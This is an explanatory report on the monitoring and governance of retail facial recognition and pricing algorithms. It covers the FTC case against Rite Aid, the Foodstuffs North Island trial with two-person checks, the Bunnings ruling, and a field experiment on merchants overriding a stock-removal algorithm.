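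The grocers' IT departments barely appear in accounts of the tests. Eversight's *AI for Brand & Retail Revenue Performance* lists the product's users as revenue management, trade marketing, sales, pricing and merchant teams. IT probably helped to connect the software, since Eversight begins each rollout by gathering technical as well as business requirements, and one of its testimonials comes from a chief data and analytics officer. But no grocer has described a joint team of IT and business staff that oversaw the software. New York has asked for Instacart's agreements with 14 retailers and brands, including Costco and Target. Any such agreements might show who could approve or stop a test, but they probably wouldn't show whether a pricing department consulted its company's engineers before signing.

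## Rite Aid and facial recognition without monitoring

Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, used facial recognition from October 2012 to July 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting, according to *Rite Aid ‘left its customers facing humiliation,’ says FTC* (Meyer, 2023). The software compared the face of each person in a store with a watchlist, a database of enrolled faces, and alerted staff when two faces seemed to match. A shopper wrongly identified by an alert, known as a false positive, could leave without a prescription, or face a search or the police. These harms are more serious than those in the Instacart tests, where a shopper might have paid a little more for eggs.

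Most of the public detail comes from a complaint the FTC (2023) filed in federal court that December. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. In a press release, Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition, which it described as a pilot in a limited number of stores. The FTC says the system was used in hundreds of stores and treats the pilot as an early stage that ended when the company expanded the system. Rite Aid's press release doesn't dispute any particular figure, and many of the FTC's figures appear to come from the system's records.

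### From a photograph to an instruction

Rite Aid enrolled people in the watchlist if it believed they had committed or attempted a crime in one of its stores, or if the police had asked shops to look out for them. Employees took pictures from security cameras, the facial recognition cameras or their own phones, and sometimes photographed a driving licence or a video monitor. Each entry also included whatever Rite Aid knew of the person's name, year of birth and alleged behaviour. The company trained store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The list grew to at least tens of thousands of people, and Rite Aid generally kept their pictures indefinitely.

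Cameras were meant to capture images of everyone who entered or moved through a store. The software compared these live images with the watchlist and gave each possible match a confidence score, an estimate of how likely it was that both pictures showed the same person. If the score passed a threshold, which Rite Aid chose in consultation with its vendors, the software sent an alert.

The alert went to an employee's company phone. It usually showed the enrolled picture, the live picture and an instruction, but not the confidence score, so the employee couldn't tell a match that had barely passed the threshold from a much stronger one.

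For most enrolments the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant staff were to ask the person to leave and call the police if they refused. Other instructions were to observe the person and offer customer service, to escort a patient to the pharmacy, or to call 911 about someone potentially violent. Employees were to follow the instruction only if they believed the match was accurate, so every decision was formally made by a person.

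Rite Aid's head office planned the system, wrote its policies and directly supervised its introduction. Regional and store employees operated it, and two vendors ran and supported the technology at Rite Aid's direction. The FTC doesn't name the vendors, but Gizmodo, citing a Reuters investigation, identifies them as FaceFirst, which supplied the system until 2017, and DeepCam, which Rite Aid began switching to in 2018. It is unclear which head office department was in charge or what the company's IT staff did to run the system day to day.

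### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts, because very few shoppers are on the watchlist. Suppose 10,000 people visit a group of stores, 10 of them are on the list, and the software flags 99% of the people on the list and 0.5% of everyone else. It will flag about 10 people correctly (99% of 10) and about 50 wrongly (0.5% of 9,990), so only about one alert in six will be right.

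The result depends on how many enrolled people walk in, how many of them the software detects, and how often it flags somebody else. The table changes these one or two at a time. All figures are hypothetical.

| Case, with 10,000 shoppers | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 enrolled shoppers, 99% detection, 0.5% false positives | 10 | 50 | 1 in 6 |
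| 100 enrolled shoppers instead of 10 | 99 | 50 | 2 in 3 |
| Blurred pictures raise false positives to 2% | 10 | 200 | 1 in 21 |
| A stricter threshold gives 90% detection and 0.1% false positives | 9 | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

The stricter threshold misses one more enrolled person than the original setting but flags 40 fewer innocent people. Whether that is better depends on what employees do when the system flags someone. A retailer might accept more false alerts if employees only watch the person than if they tell the person to leave. An engineer can measure the error rates at each setting, but someone who knows how staff respond to alerts should also be involved in choosing one.

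A longer watchlist makes false alerts more common because the software compares each shopper with more faces. If each comparison has a one in four million chance of a false match, a shopper who isn't on a list of 20,000 people has about a 0.5% chance of triggering an alert, as in the first case. With 40,000 people on the list, the chance is about 1%. If the additional people live in other cities, the number of correct alerts barely changes, and only one alert in 11 is correct. A list of 500 people enrolled nearby would produce about one false alert per 10,000 shoppers and would still catch most of the thieves if they tend to steal close to home.

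Rite Aid's instruction to enrol as many people as possible and its practice of matching shoppers against people enrolled in distant stores were therefore decisions about accuracy as well as security. Nobody knows what share of Rite Aid's alerts were false, because the company did not measure it.

### What the employee had to judge

In the first case, staff receive 60 alerts, 50 of them false. If they reject four out of five false alerts, they still confront 10 innocent people, about as many as the enrolled people they stop. These judgements are hard because the software selects faces it rates as similar, and the employee has only two small pictures to compare while the customer may be about to leave.

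Rite Aid gave its employees little training in using its facial recognition system. Its policy called for one to two hours, but in nearly all cases the company had no record that an employee had completed the training. The materials mostly covered how to use the website and app and how to enrol people, with at most a brief mention of false positives. According to the FTC, Rite Aid never taught anyone how to compare two faces or how to tell whether a live image was good enough to use. Some employees used the system without authorisation or any training.

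The company's one check was that an employee had to call out the name on the watchlist entry before asking someone to leave. But by July 2020 most entries had no first or last name. Staff recorded thousands of cases in which they asked people to leave because of an alert for a nameless entry. They could have asked for identification, but Rite Aid did not require it, and an identity card would have done little to confirm the match without a name on the entry.

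Confidence scores would have helped employees identify weak matches, but staff can misread them. Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, recalls a skating rink in Detroit that turned away a teenager after its system matched her, with 97% confidence, to someone who had been in a fight there. She had never been to the rink before. The share of such alerts that are wrong also depends on how many of the people at the door are on the list, but a reader could easily take 97% to mean that only three in 100 are wrong.

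Bedoya, then one of the FTC's three commissioners, also points to automation bias. In one incident, Rite Aid's system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the alert was wrong. Rite Aid investigated the incident internally but, the FTC alleges, did not change its policies.

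Employees sometimes departed from the system's instructions, often by treating people more harshly. Between December 2019 and July 2020, when an alert told them to observe a person or provide customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. These overrides increased the harm a false match could do, though overrides are usually a safeguard. A manager who checked the overrides for patterns, as the EDPS checklist recommends, could have found this one in the company's own records.

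### The alerts that could not be right

The first vendor's product could not record what happened after an alert. The second vendor's product let employees "resolve" each alert, for example by marking it a "Bad Match" or noting that they had asked the person to leave. Rite Aid's policy required employees to resolve every alert, but they left about two thirds unresolved between December 2019 and July 2020.

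Staff still marked thousands of alerts as false in those months. This incomplete record can't establish the overall error rate, since staff may have been more likely to report some outcomes than others. But Rite Aid could have used it to identify which watchlist entries were causing false alerts, and the times and places of the alerts were enough to reveal other faults.

Over the same period, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. Distance alone doesn't prove an error, because a shoplifter can travel, but more than 2,000 alerts followed another alert for the same entry so quickly, and from so far away, that one person could not plausibly have caused both. In the most extreme case, a single entry produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores from Los Angeles to New York. Some employees asked customers to leave because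 of that entry.

A store in the Bronx added another person to the watchlist on 16 May 2020. By July the entry had generated more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the alerts, and it was always "Bad Match". The entry stayed on the watchlist. An entry from Norfolk, Virginia, also stayed on. It set off alerts in Los Angeles, Detroit and Mount Vernon, New York, within about 24 hours. Staff reported over 100 bad matches to the Norfolk entry, while employees elsewhere barred people from stores because of it.

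The Bronx entry accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts while it was on the list, which implies more than 20,000 alerts across the chain in about two months. The 130 stores in the five-day episode were a majority of those with the system, so probably fewer than 280 stores had it. The average was therefore roughly one to three alerts per store per day. As with the earlier bad markdowns, the pattern was visible only across all the stores.

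A simple database query listing every entry with alerts in two distant cities on the same day would have caught the Bronx and Norfolk entries. An engineer could have written the query, and someone in security could have removed the entries it found. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false positives and did not ask its vendors to test accuracy regularly.

Individual warnings reached people with influence. Store employees expressed frustration about false alerts for people enrolled at distant stores. A Rite Aid executive told a vendor that an entry uploaded earlier that day with an instruction to contact the police had already caused "dozens of false alerts". Another employee told a vendor that most of the enrolled images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate. The cameras did not adjust to daylight, and many incidents happened at night, when the pictures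 were worst. Rite Aid's standards required even lighting, a neutral expression and no glasses, but staff regularly enrolled pictures that did not meet them.

### Who bore the errors

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Shoppers in Black, Asian and Latino neighbourhoods were therefore more likely to encounter the system. Rite Aid had prioritised what it called "urban" areas and stores along public transport routes, and the FTC alleges that it never considered whom this would affect.

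The evidence about accuracy is less direct. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores than alerts in mainly White areas. The same was true of alerts for entries with typically feminine names compared with masculine ones. Low-scoring alerts were more often false, so these groups probably experienced more errors per alert. In its press release, the FTC states more firmly that the system was more likely to generate false positives in Black and Asian communities. The scores support that conclusion, but confirming it would have required a complete record of which alerts were false, which Rite Aid did not have.

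Customers complained to Rite Aid, but the company did not use their complaints to correct the system. One mother reported that staff had stopped and searched her 11-year-old daughter because of a false match, and that she had missed work because the girl was so distraught. Several customers said they believed the stops were racial profiling. Rite Aid told employees not to reveal the use of facial recognition to customers or the media, so shoppers could complain about a stop without knowing that a facial recognition match had prompted it.

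### The pilot and the vendors' disclaimers

Rite Aid tried the first vendor's system in a small number of stores before expanding it. In a pilot, a few trained people can check every alert and count the false positives, but according to the FTC, the company did not measure their rate. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance", which concerns the retailer's reputation rather than the people the system might wrongly accuse.

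The first vendor's disclaimers gave Rite Aid a reason to test the product. The vendor's contract made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the product's facial recognition and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. At least some of the product's alerts also carried a notice that the recipient bore the entire risk as to the quality of the information. Rite Aid did not ask this vendor whether anyone had tested the product for accuracy.

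By the time it changed vendors, Rite Aid knew, or should have known, that the first system produced many false alerts. It again did not seek any test results before trying and adopting the replacement. In its alerts, the new vendor described each match as "probable", warned that the technology could not guarantee a perfect result, and advised discretion.

A vendor has some reason not to guarantee accuracy, because it can't control the lighting in a customer's stores or the pictures that the customer's staff enrol. A disclaimer therefore doesn't prove that a product is bad, but it does mean that the deployer has to check the accuracy itself. Rite Aid's vendors left the risk with the company, which instead relied on the judgement of store employees who had neither the scores nor the training to judge well. The disclaimers didn't protect Rite Aid from the FTC, which named the company and a subsidiary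 as defendants but neither vendor.

Rite Aid did involve IT in reviewing vendors. A November 2016 policy required the chief information security officer to evaluate each new vendor's technology and review the contract. The standard questions concerned data security, such as whether anyone had assessed the vendor's systems and what controls it used. A vendor could answer them all satisfactorily without revealing how often its software mistook one person's face for another's. The policy was in force when Rite Aid adopted the second vendor's system, but the FTC doesn't report whether that vendor was reviewed.

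The FTC also alleges that Rite Aid often failed to follow this procedure. The company assessed some vendors by phone or in meetings and kept no written answers. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had warned by January 2020 that Rite Aid was not consistently reassessing its vendors, as its policy required, and the lapses continued until November 2021. The information security department had a formal duty to review vendors, but the complaint does not identify any department with a comparable duty to review the accuracy of facial recognition.

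### How the system came to an end

Rite Aid switched the system off in 2020, while Reuters was investigating it. The FTC alleges that the company stopped only after learning that press coverage was imminent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rite Aid Drops Facial Recognition Tech* reports that Rite Aid told Reuters the decision was partly due to "a larger industry conversation" about the technology. In 2023 Rite Aid added that it had stopped before the FTC's investigation began, and all three statements can be true.

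Rite Aid could turn off facial recognition everywhere once its leaders decided to, but it had no rule for when they should. If the company had tracked errors and wrongful stops, exceeding an agreed limit on either could have triggered a review years earlier.

### What the order requires

The terms of the settlement are in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, which a federal judge signed on 23 February 2024 and the court filed three days later. The order bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores, pharmacies and online shops for five years. It also requires the company to delete the pictures and videos it collected for the system, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the FTC described the case as its first enforcement action over alleged discrimination through automated decisions.

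The order lasts for 20 years, well beyond the ban. During that time, Rite Aid must set up a monitoring programme before using any other automated biometric system for security or surveillance, such as software that recognises people by voice or gait. The same condition would apply to facial recognition after the ban. The programme's main requirements closely match the alleged failures.

Rite Aid would have to put the programme in writing and name one or more qualified employees to coordinate and take responsibility for it. Before using a system, and at least once a year afterwards, it would have to assess how wrong outputs could harm shoppers. The assessment would cover the location of the stores, the equipment, the data used to train the software and whether the system might make more errors for some groups.

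Rite Aid must test the system before launch and at least every 12 months, under conditions that closely match those in its stores and with people who have agreed to take part. The tests must determine how often the outputs are wrong, why, and whether the error rate differs by characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Good results from a vendor's laboratory would not be enough if Rite Aid planned to use blurry cameras at night.

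Everyone who operates or oversees the system must receive training at least once a year in how to judge whether an output is right, how to recognise an unsuitable image, and how automation bias can affect them. Rite Aid must also review how operators respond to alerts and remove those who break the order's rules or increase the risk to shoppers.

For each output, the company must record any judgement that it was wrong and any action staff took because of it. At least monthly, it must check the watchlist for entries linked to two or more wrong outputs and remove them as soon as practicable. This rule would probably have caught the Bronx entry at its first review, because staff had marked some of its alerts as bad matches. But the rule works only if employees report errors, and at Rite Aid they had left most alerts unresolved.

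Vendors would have to agree by contract to the programme's requirements and give Rite Aid the information it needs for its assessments. They could still refuse to guarantee accuracy, but Rite Aid would then need scientific evidence from elsewhere that the outputs were likely to be accurate, because it may not use a system without such evidence.

Rite Aid must notify shoppers in writing when it enrols them in a biometric system, and when it takes action against them that could cause harm, with exceptions for safety and for some security incidents. The notice must include the reason and where to complain. The company must investigate each complaint, acknowledge it within seven days and give its conclusions within another 30. Signs in the stores must disclose any biometric system in use. A later section covers the EU's rules on biometric systems, along with the AI Act.

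Rite Aid must stop using a system if it lacks sound scientific evidence that the system is accurate. It must also stop if it has reason to believe that errors could cause substantial harm, and changes to the programme do not promptly remove the risk. The board must receive the assessment and the programme documents at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify to the FTC each year that the company is complying with the order.

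The order leaves the company to decide who can switch a system off between those annual reports. It is stricter about data security, where the employee in charge of the programme must report directly to top executives, including the chief executive and chief information officer, and an independent assessor must examine the programme every two years. The biometric programme has no such reporting line or outside assessor. Bedoya calls the order a "baseline" and warns that companies that break the law with such systems in future should be ready to accept an independent assessor. He also argues that businesses should never automate some decisions, however good the monitoring.

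The order doesn't require a joint team, but no single department could easily run the programme. IT or a vendor would have to test the cameras and keep the logs, store security would have to train staff and review their actions, and customer service or legal staff would probably handle complaints. The named coordinator would be responsible for coordinating these departments, which solves part of the Friday evening problem if the coordinator has enough authority over all of them.

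### Whether Rite Aid ever ran the programme

Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy proceedings when it agreed to the order. It became insolvent again in 2025, long before the ban on facial recognition could expire. During the ban, Rite Aid had to create the monitoring programme only if it wanted to use another kind of biometric system. It is unclear whether the company ever did.

The clauses describe in detail what one regulator thinks monitoring should include, but Rite Aid's experience gives no evidence of how well they work in a store. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand grocer, later applied one of the central ideas in a trial where trained staff checked each match before anyone acted on it.

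## Foodstuffs North Island and a facial recognition trial with staff checks

Foodstuffs North Island franchises more than 300 New Zealand supermarkets, and 25 of them tested facial recognition from 8 February to 7 September 2024. As at Rite Aid, cameras compared every shopper with a watchlist and alerted staff to possible matches. But two trained employees had to agree that a match was right before anyone approached the shopper. Foodstuffs paid Scarlatti, an analytics firm, to design and evaluate the trial.

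New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, had recommended the trial and held an inquiry alongside it. He wanted to know whether the system complied with the Privacy Act and whether it reduced serious crime more than less intrusive methods did, according to his office's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. The stores had already tried extra security, new layouts and, in smaller shops, fog cannons. Guards could recognise returning offenders only from memory, and only while on shift.

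### How a person got onto a watchlist

Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a privacy assessment updated as the trial ended, sets out the company's rules. Authorised store employees could enrol a person from the store's own security footage after an incident such as a theft, threat or assault, or if the person came back in breach of a ban. Two authorised employees had to check that the person met the criteria and that the entry was accurate. They could not enrol children or people with a disability. Offenders stayed on the list for up to two years and accomplices, such as a getaway driver, for three months.

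Each store kept its own watchlist and did not share it. This kept the lists short and prevented alerts about people enrolled at distant stores, which Rite Aid's stores had received. However, a violent customer enrolled at one store could enter a nearby supermarket without setting off an alert.

A store could add a person to the list without outside approval. People on the list could email head office to ask for removal, but the store that had added them decided whether to remove them.

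### What the two employees checked

The software turned each shopper's face into a template, a numerical description of its features, and compared it with the templates on the list. If the match score reached 90%, the software alerted two specially trained team members, according to Supermarket News' *FSNI Facial Recognition Trial Ends*. Staff acted only if both team members agreed that the faces were "reasonably identical".

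As with Rite Aid's confidence scores, the 90% threshold that the company calls an "accuracy level" doesn't mean that nine in ten alerts are right.

During the trial the system scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting the same shopper again on each scan, and deleted 99.999% of the images within a minute. It produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208, or 69%. Each store averaged about one alert every three days, compared with roughly one to three a day at Rite Aid. Employees who get so few alerts have time to examine each one and less reason to start confirming matches without checking them.

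Staff did not confirm the other 534 alerts. If all of those were false, and the only false matches staff confirmed were the nine later found to have led them to approach the wrong person, the two-person check stopped about 98% of false matches. This estimate is rough, because staff may have rejected correct alerts or confirmed wrong ones without anybody noticing. Still, without the check, staff might have approached several hundred of the wrong people.

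A second checker helps most when the two people judge separately. If each wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one false match in 100 will get past both. In a store, however, both employees look at the same two pictures, and the second may already know what the first thinks. The company's rules do not require them to decide separately. When the watchlist picture is blurred, both are likely to make the same mistake, and adding a third or fourth person would not help much.

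### The woman in Rotorua

In April 2024, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua mistook a customer for a thief. She took a claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal (Wright, 2024, *Fighting violence with facial recognition*).

The inquiry traced a serious misidentification, evidently this one, to four factors, including the company's failure to check its watchlists for low-quality images. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen's critical guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, reports this detail and cites the inquiry report by page and paragraph. The Commissioner said the company should have looked for poor images before the trial went live. The human check therefore began to fail months before the woman walked in, when someone enrolled a picture too poor to compare with anyone.

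The number of known errors grew as more people examined the trial. In September 2024, Foodstuffs North Island reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff established the customer's identity only after speaking to them. In June 2025, RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reported that nine people had been misidentified and approached, two of whom were asked to leave. RNZ attributed every case to human error.

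Human error only partly explains the misidentifications. The software proposed the wrong person each time, and the employees failed to reject the match. Blaming only the employees suggests more training as the remedy, but checking the watchlist for blurred pictures might have prevented some of the alerts.

Even nine may be too low. Sagen quotes the inquiry's estimate of up to 13 failures of the verification process, including approaches made without two people confirming the match. For another 104 alerts, the stores' notes were too poor to tell what had happened. In 31 of these, staff clearly approached the person but did not record whether the match was right. Sagen adds the two figures to get 117 potential failures. Many of the 104 poorly recorded alerts were probably handled correctly, but the stores can't show that they were, and an evaluator needs to know this to work out an error rate.

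The error rate also depends on the denominator. The trial made nine errors in 226 million scans, but nearly all of those scans ended with a deleted image and no contact with staff. Compared with the 1,208 confirmed matches, the rate is about one in 134.

### Who monitored the trial and who could pause it

Three groups from outside the stores oversaw the trial. Scarlatti monitored it and collected the data. Head office was to audit each store periodically, checking what information the store collected and who had logged in. The Commissioner's staff visited ten stores and interviewed employees, although Sagen points out that Foodstuffs supervised the interviews.

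IT has little visible role in Foodstuffs North Island's account. The Australian company Vix Vizion supplied the software, and contractors installed it under agreements that required them to fix problems promptly. The assessment includes no role for an internal technology team in monitoring errors. Foodstuffs' general counsel, Julian Benefield, answered a radio programme's question about how the company could measure avoided incidents. Responsibility was shared more between the stores and head office than between IT and a business unit. The assessment does not specify which engineer should be told if an employee notices that the cameras perform badly in evening light.

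It also does not name anyone who could pause the system, in one store or in all of them, and it sets no number of errors that would trigger a pause. Head office clearly had some power of this kind, since according to Sagen it halted facial recognition in 2021 at stores that later joined the trial. The trial ran for another five months after the Rotorua case. Continuing may have been right, but without a stated limit it is impossible to tell whether one serious error was within what the company had agreed to accept.

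### Estimating incidents that did not happen

Scarlatti concluded that facial recognition had reduced serious harmful behaviour, which included assaults, verbal abuse and disorderly conduct, by an estimated 16%. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* quotes Scarlatti as finding "strong quantitative evidence" of the effect. Foodstuffs now says about 115 events were prevented, which is between four and five per store over seven months. With a 16% reduction, that implies the 25 stores had around 600 events and would otherwise have had around 720.

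The evaluators had to estimate how many assaults there would have been without the cameras. They originally planned to compare the trial stores with similar stores that had no facial recognition. According to Sagen, who again cites the inquiry report, the comparison stores lost enthusiasm and reported worse data over the months. The study became non-randomised and relied on changes in outcomes over time.

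A hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose trial stores record 100 serious incidents before the cameras arrive and 84 in the same number of months afterwards. If incidents at comparison stores stay at 100, the cameras appear to have cut incidents by 16%. If incidents there also fall, to 90, most of the drop would have happened anyway and the effect is about 7%. If they rise to 110, the effect is about 24%. With patchy data from the comparison stores, the evaluators can't be sure which case applies.

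Recorded crime across all the company's supermarkets varied a lot in 2024. Incidents fell 8% in April to June from the previous quarter, and in July to September they were 41% higher than a year earlier. When RNZ (2024) asked in September for figures from the 25 trial stores, Benefield could not yet supply them, but said the evaluator was "very confident" of its preliminary finding.

The estimate could be off in other ways. If stores joined because they had just had a bad year, incidents might have fallen anyway. Staff who take part in a study of violence may also report more of it, which would hide some of the benefit. Some offenders may have gone to a different shop.

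The estimate of avoided incidents changed from 130 in the early results to about 100 in December 2024 and then to 115, but the direction of the finding stayed the same. It is reasonable to believe the system prevented some serious incidents, but much less reasonable to treat 16% as a precise figure that another retailer could expect.

Adam Barker, a director of Scarlatti, told BusinessDesk (*Foodstuffs’ facial recognition trial reduces harm incidents by 16%*) that around half the reduction came from staff approaching repeat offenders before they could do more harm. Wright reports that the rest came from deterrence. On Barker's figures, interventions prevented about 50 incidents, or one for every 24 confirmed matches. This half of the benefit depends on employees as much as on software, so a store with the same cameras but nobody free to respond would probably get only the deterrence.

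### The Commissioner's finding and the objections

The Commissioner found in June 2025 that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) calls the intrusion high because the system collects every visitor's face, but finds that the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. It accepts that the trial reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence, but advises "a degree of caution" about the results.

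The finding applies only to the trial as the stores ran it, with those safeguards. The Commissioner listed improvements for the company to make before it used the system permanently or in more supermarkets, and set out expectations for other retailers in nine areas, including policies, training, audits and accountability, according to MinterEllison's *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025). Other retailers can't rely on the Foodstuffs finding alone to justify installing the cameras. Warner, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, repeats the warning that the report is "not a green light" for the sector.

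Bias is the hardest objection to answer. Overseas developers built the technology, and it lacks training data for New Zealand's population. The Commissioner could not be fully confident that it treats Māori and Pacific people fairly, so made human checks a condition of use. Foodstuffs says that NIST has tested the software for accuracy and demographic bias, and that it trains staff to recognise bias, including their own. But human checks correct any bias in the software only if staff are better than the software at telling Māori and Pacific faces apart, which the trial did not measure.

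The trial also gathered no data on the ethnicity of the people staff misidentified. A critic quoted in Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* argued that a responsible company would have found a legal and moral way to get it. But nine cases would have been too few to compare error rates between groups. Ethnicity data for all 1,742 alerts would have been more informative, but collecting it would have meant recording more sensitive information about people who had only come in to buy food.

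On consent, Sagen cites a survey in the inquiry report in which only 67% of customers knew their store used facial recognition. The company had put up signs in English and Māori at every entrance, and said most people in its own survey broadly supported the system. The Commissioner noted that a majority preferred more security staff in principle. Sagen argues that people in many towns have so little choice of supermarket that walking past a sign into a store is weak evidence of consent.

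The evaluator judged that facial recognition most likely increases the chance of staff wrongly approaching someone, because they approach more people overall, but concluded that the benefits outweighed the harms. On the published figures, the trial avoided about a dozen serious incidents for each person known to have been wrongly approached. An employee who would otherwise have been punched may readily accept that trade-off, but the woman misidentified in Rotorua did not agree to it. She needed a way to prove her identity on the spot and someone with the authority to put things right.

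Sagen also questions the independence of both assessments, since Foodstuffs paid the evaluator and the Commissioner's office had proposed the trial it later assessed. Neither fact shows that the results are wrong. In its inquiry, the office criticised the watchlist images and the record-keeping, which it might have left out if it were determined to protect the project. But Sagen's point about the weakened comparison group holds regardless of who paid for the evaluation.

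### What Foodstuffs changed afterwards

After the trial, Foodstuffs kept the system running in the 25 stores while it waited for the evaluation. In April 2026, RNZ's *Two Waikato Bunnings stores switch on facial recognition technology* (2026) still listed 25 stores, 15 PAK'nSAVE and 10 New World. Foodstuffs North Island's newer *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) says the stores intend to keep using the system, under rules that differ from the earlier ones in several ways.

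| Rule | September 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match threshold | 90% | 93% |
| Theft that can lead to enrolment | Any theft or attempt | High-value items only |
| Breach of a ban | Any ban from the store | Only a ban for harmful behaviour |
| Deletion when there is no match | Immediately | Within 60 seconds |
| Deletion of the shopper's image after an alert | Within 24 hours if staff reject the match | At midnight the same day |
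| Record sent to head office | None specified for each alert | Automatic email for each alert, kept for three years |
| Regular watchlist review | None specified | Every quarter |

The evaluator and the Commissioner had both recommended a higher threshold. The Commissioner suggested 92.5%, and the company went slightly further.

Two other changes address the Rotorua case more directly. Employees must now take reasonable steps to ensure that a picture is good quality before enrolling it. In the quarterly reviews, the company looks for poor images, entries that cause too many false positives, and signs of bias. If it finds a fault, the store must delete the entry at once and retrain the staff concerned. A quarter is a long time for someone who looks like a person on the list to wait for a review, and the FTC's order against Rite Aid called for monthly checks.

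Stores now also have a procedure for misidentifications. A person whom staff have wrongly identified can choose to resolve the matter through tikanga (Māori customary practice), and the company trains staff to do this respectfully.

The automatic email should reduce the record-keeping problem, because head office no longer depends entirely on what a busy employee writes down. However, the email leaves out the shopper's image, which the system deletes at midnight. An auditor can later see that two people confirmed a match but can't check whether they were right unless the store has kept its separate security footage. Deleting images quickly protects innocent shoppers' privacy, but it also removes the best evidence of how often the system misidentifies them. A third person could review a sample of alerts the same day, before the system deletes the images.

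The new assessment still does not identify anyone with the power to pause the system. It includes a commitment to regularly review whether the settings are still right and the system is still effective and necessary, but does not specify who would act if a review found that they were not.

The evaluator estimates that the system prevented 369 serious incidents between the start of the trial and the beginning of July 2026, a reduction of 13%. The trial accounted for 115 of these, leaving about 254 over the following 22 months. That is 11 to 12 a month, compared with about 16 a month during the trial. The deterrent may be wearing off, as Sagen predicted, or the number of incidents or the way staff record them may have changed. The evaluator also attributes a 23% cut in shoplifting to the system. Thieves may be easier to deter than people who lose their temper, but a large fall in theft also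 gives the stores a commercial reason to keep a system that they justify on safety grounds.

### Bunnings and the missing procedures

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, used facial recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021. Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled in November 2024 that the company had broken the law. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists her reasons. Customers had not consented and often did not know about the cameras. Staff lacked relevant training, the company had no clear policy on the information it collected, and the technology went further than the problem required.

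Bunnings appealed, and on 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned part of the ruling. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* explains that the company could collect facial data without consent because it had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft in its stores. But the tribunal upheld findings that Bunnings had failed to put in place practices, procedures and systems to ensure it complied with privacy law, according to National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026). The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), adds that Bunnings gave customers too little notice and should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment.

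A retailer can therefore have a good enough reason to use facial recognition and still break the law by running it without proper procedures. Foodstuffs had the kind of written assessment that Bunnings lacked, and its two-person check gave the Commissioner a specific procedure to examine.

Bunnings has since started using facial recognition again, switching it on at two New Zealand stores in April 2026. Its general manager there, Melissa Haines, told RNZ that the company had learnt a lot from the Foodstuffs trial. It has set the same 93% threshold, according to Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*. iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027* reports that the Australian rollout will begin in South Australia.

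## What happens when merchants and store managers override algorithms

At Foodstuffs, trained staff rejected almost a third of the facial recognition system's alerts, and nobody could measure precisely how often the staff were right. Overrides of prices and stock orders are easier to judge, because a retailer can follow its managers in some stores, follow the algorithm in others, and compare the profits. A few firms have let researchers do this or something close to it. In these studies, overrides improved on the algorithm for some products and lost money on others.

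### New parts and old parts

At an American car parts chain, an algorithm flagged slow-selling parts for removal from stores. It forecast demand for each part at each store from data that included local car registrations, the weather and the part's history, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The chain's merchants, the corporate buyers who decide what each store stocks, rejected more than half of the algorithm's suggestions.

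Suppose a part costs the chain $40 and sells for $80. The chain estimated that holding a part in stock for a year costs 25% of its purchase price, which is $10 here. A sale brings in $40 more than the part cost, so stocking it pays only if the chance of selling it that year is above one in four. If the algorithm estimates a 15% chance, it flags the part, while a merchant who believes the chance is 50% keeps it.

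Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, report a 12-month randomised trial. For each part, the company followed the algorithm in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and removed the part there even if the merchant objected. In the other stores, the merchant's decision stood. The trial involved more than 30,000 parts, but the main analysis covers the 4,397 that the algorithm had flagged in at least 30 stores, because parts flagged in fewer stores gave too small a comparison.

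The merchants' overrides reduced the overall profitability of the parts in the trial by 5.77%. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23% on parts in their growth stage, which are new to the market, but lowered it on mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority. For example, if 5% of parts were new and all parts earned similar profits, a loss of about 7% on the other 95% would produce the overall figure.

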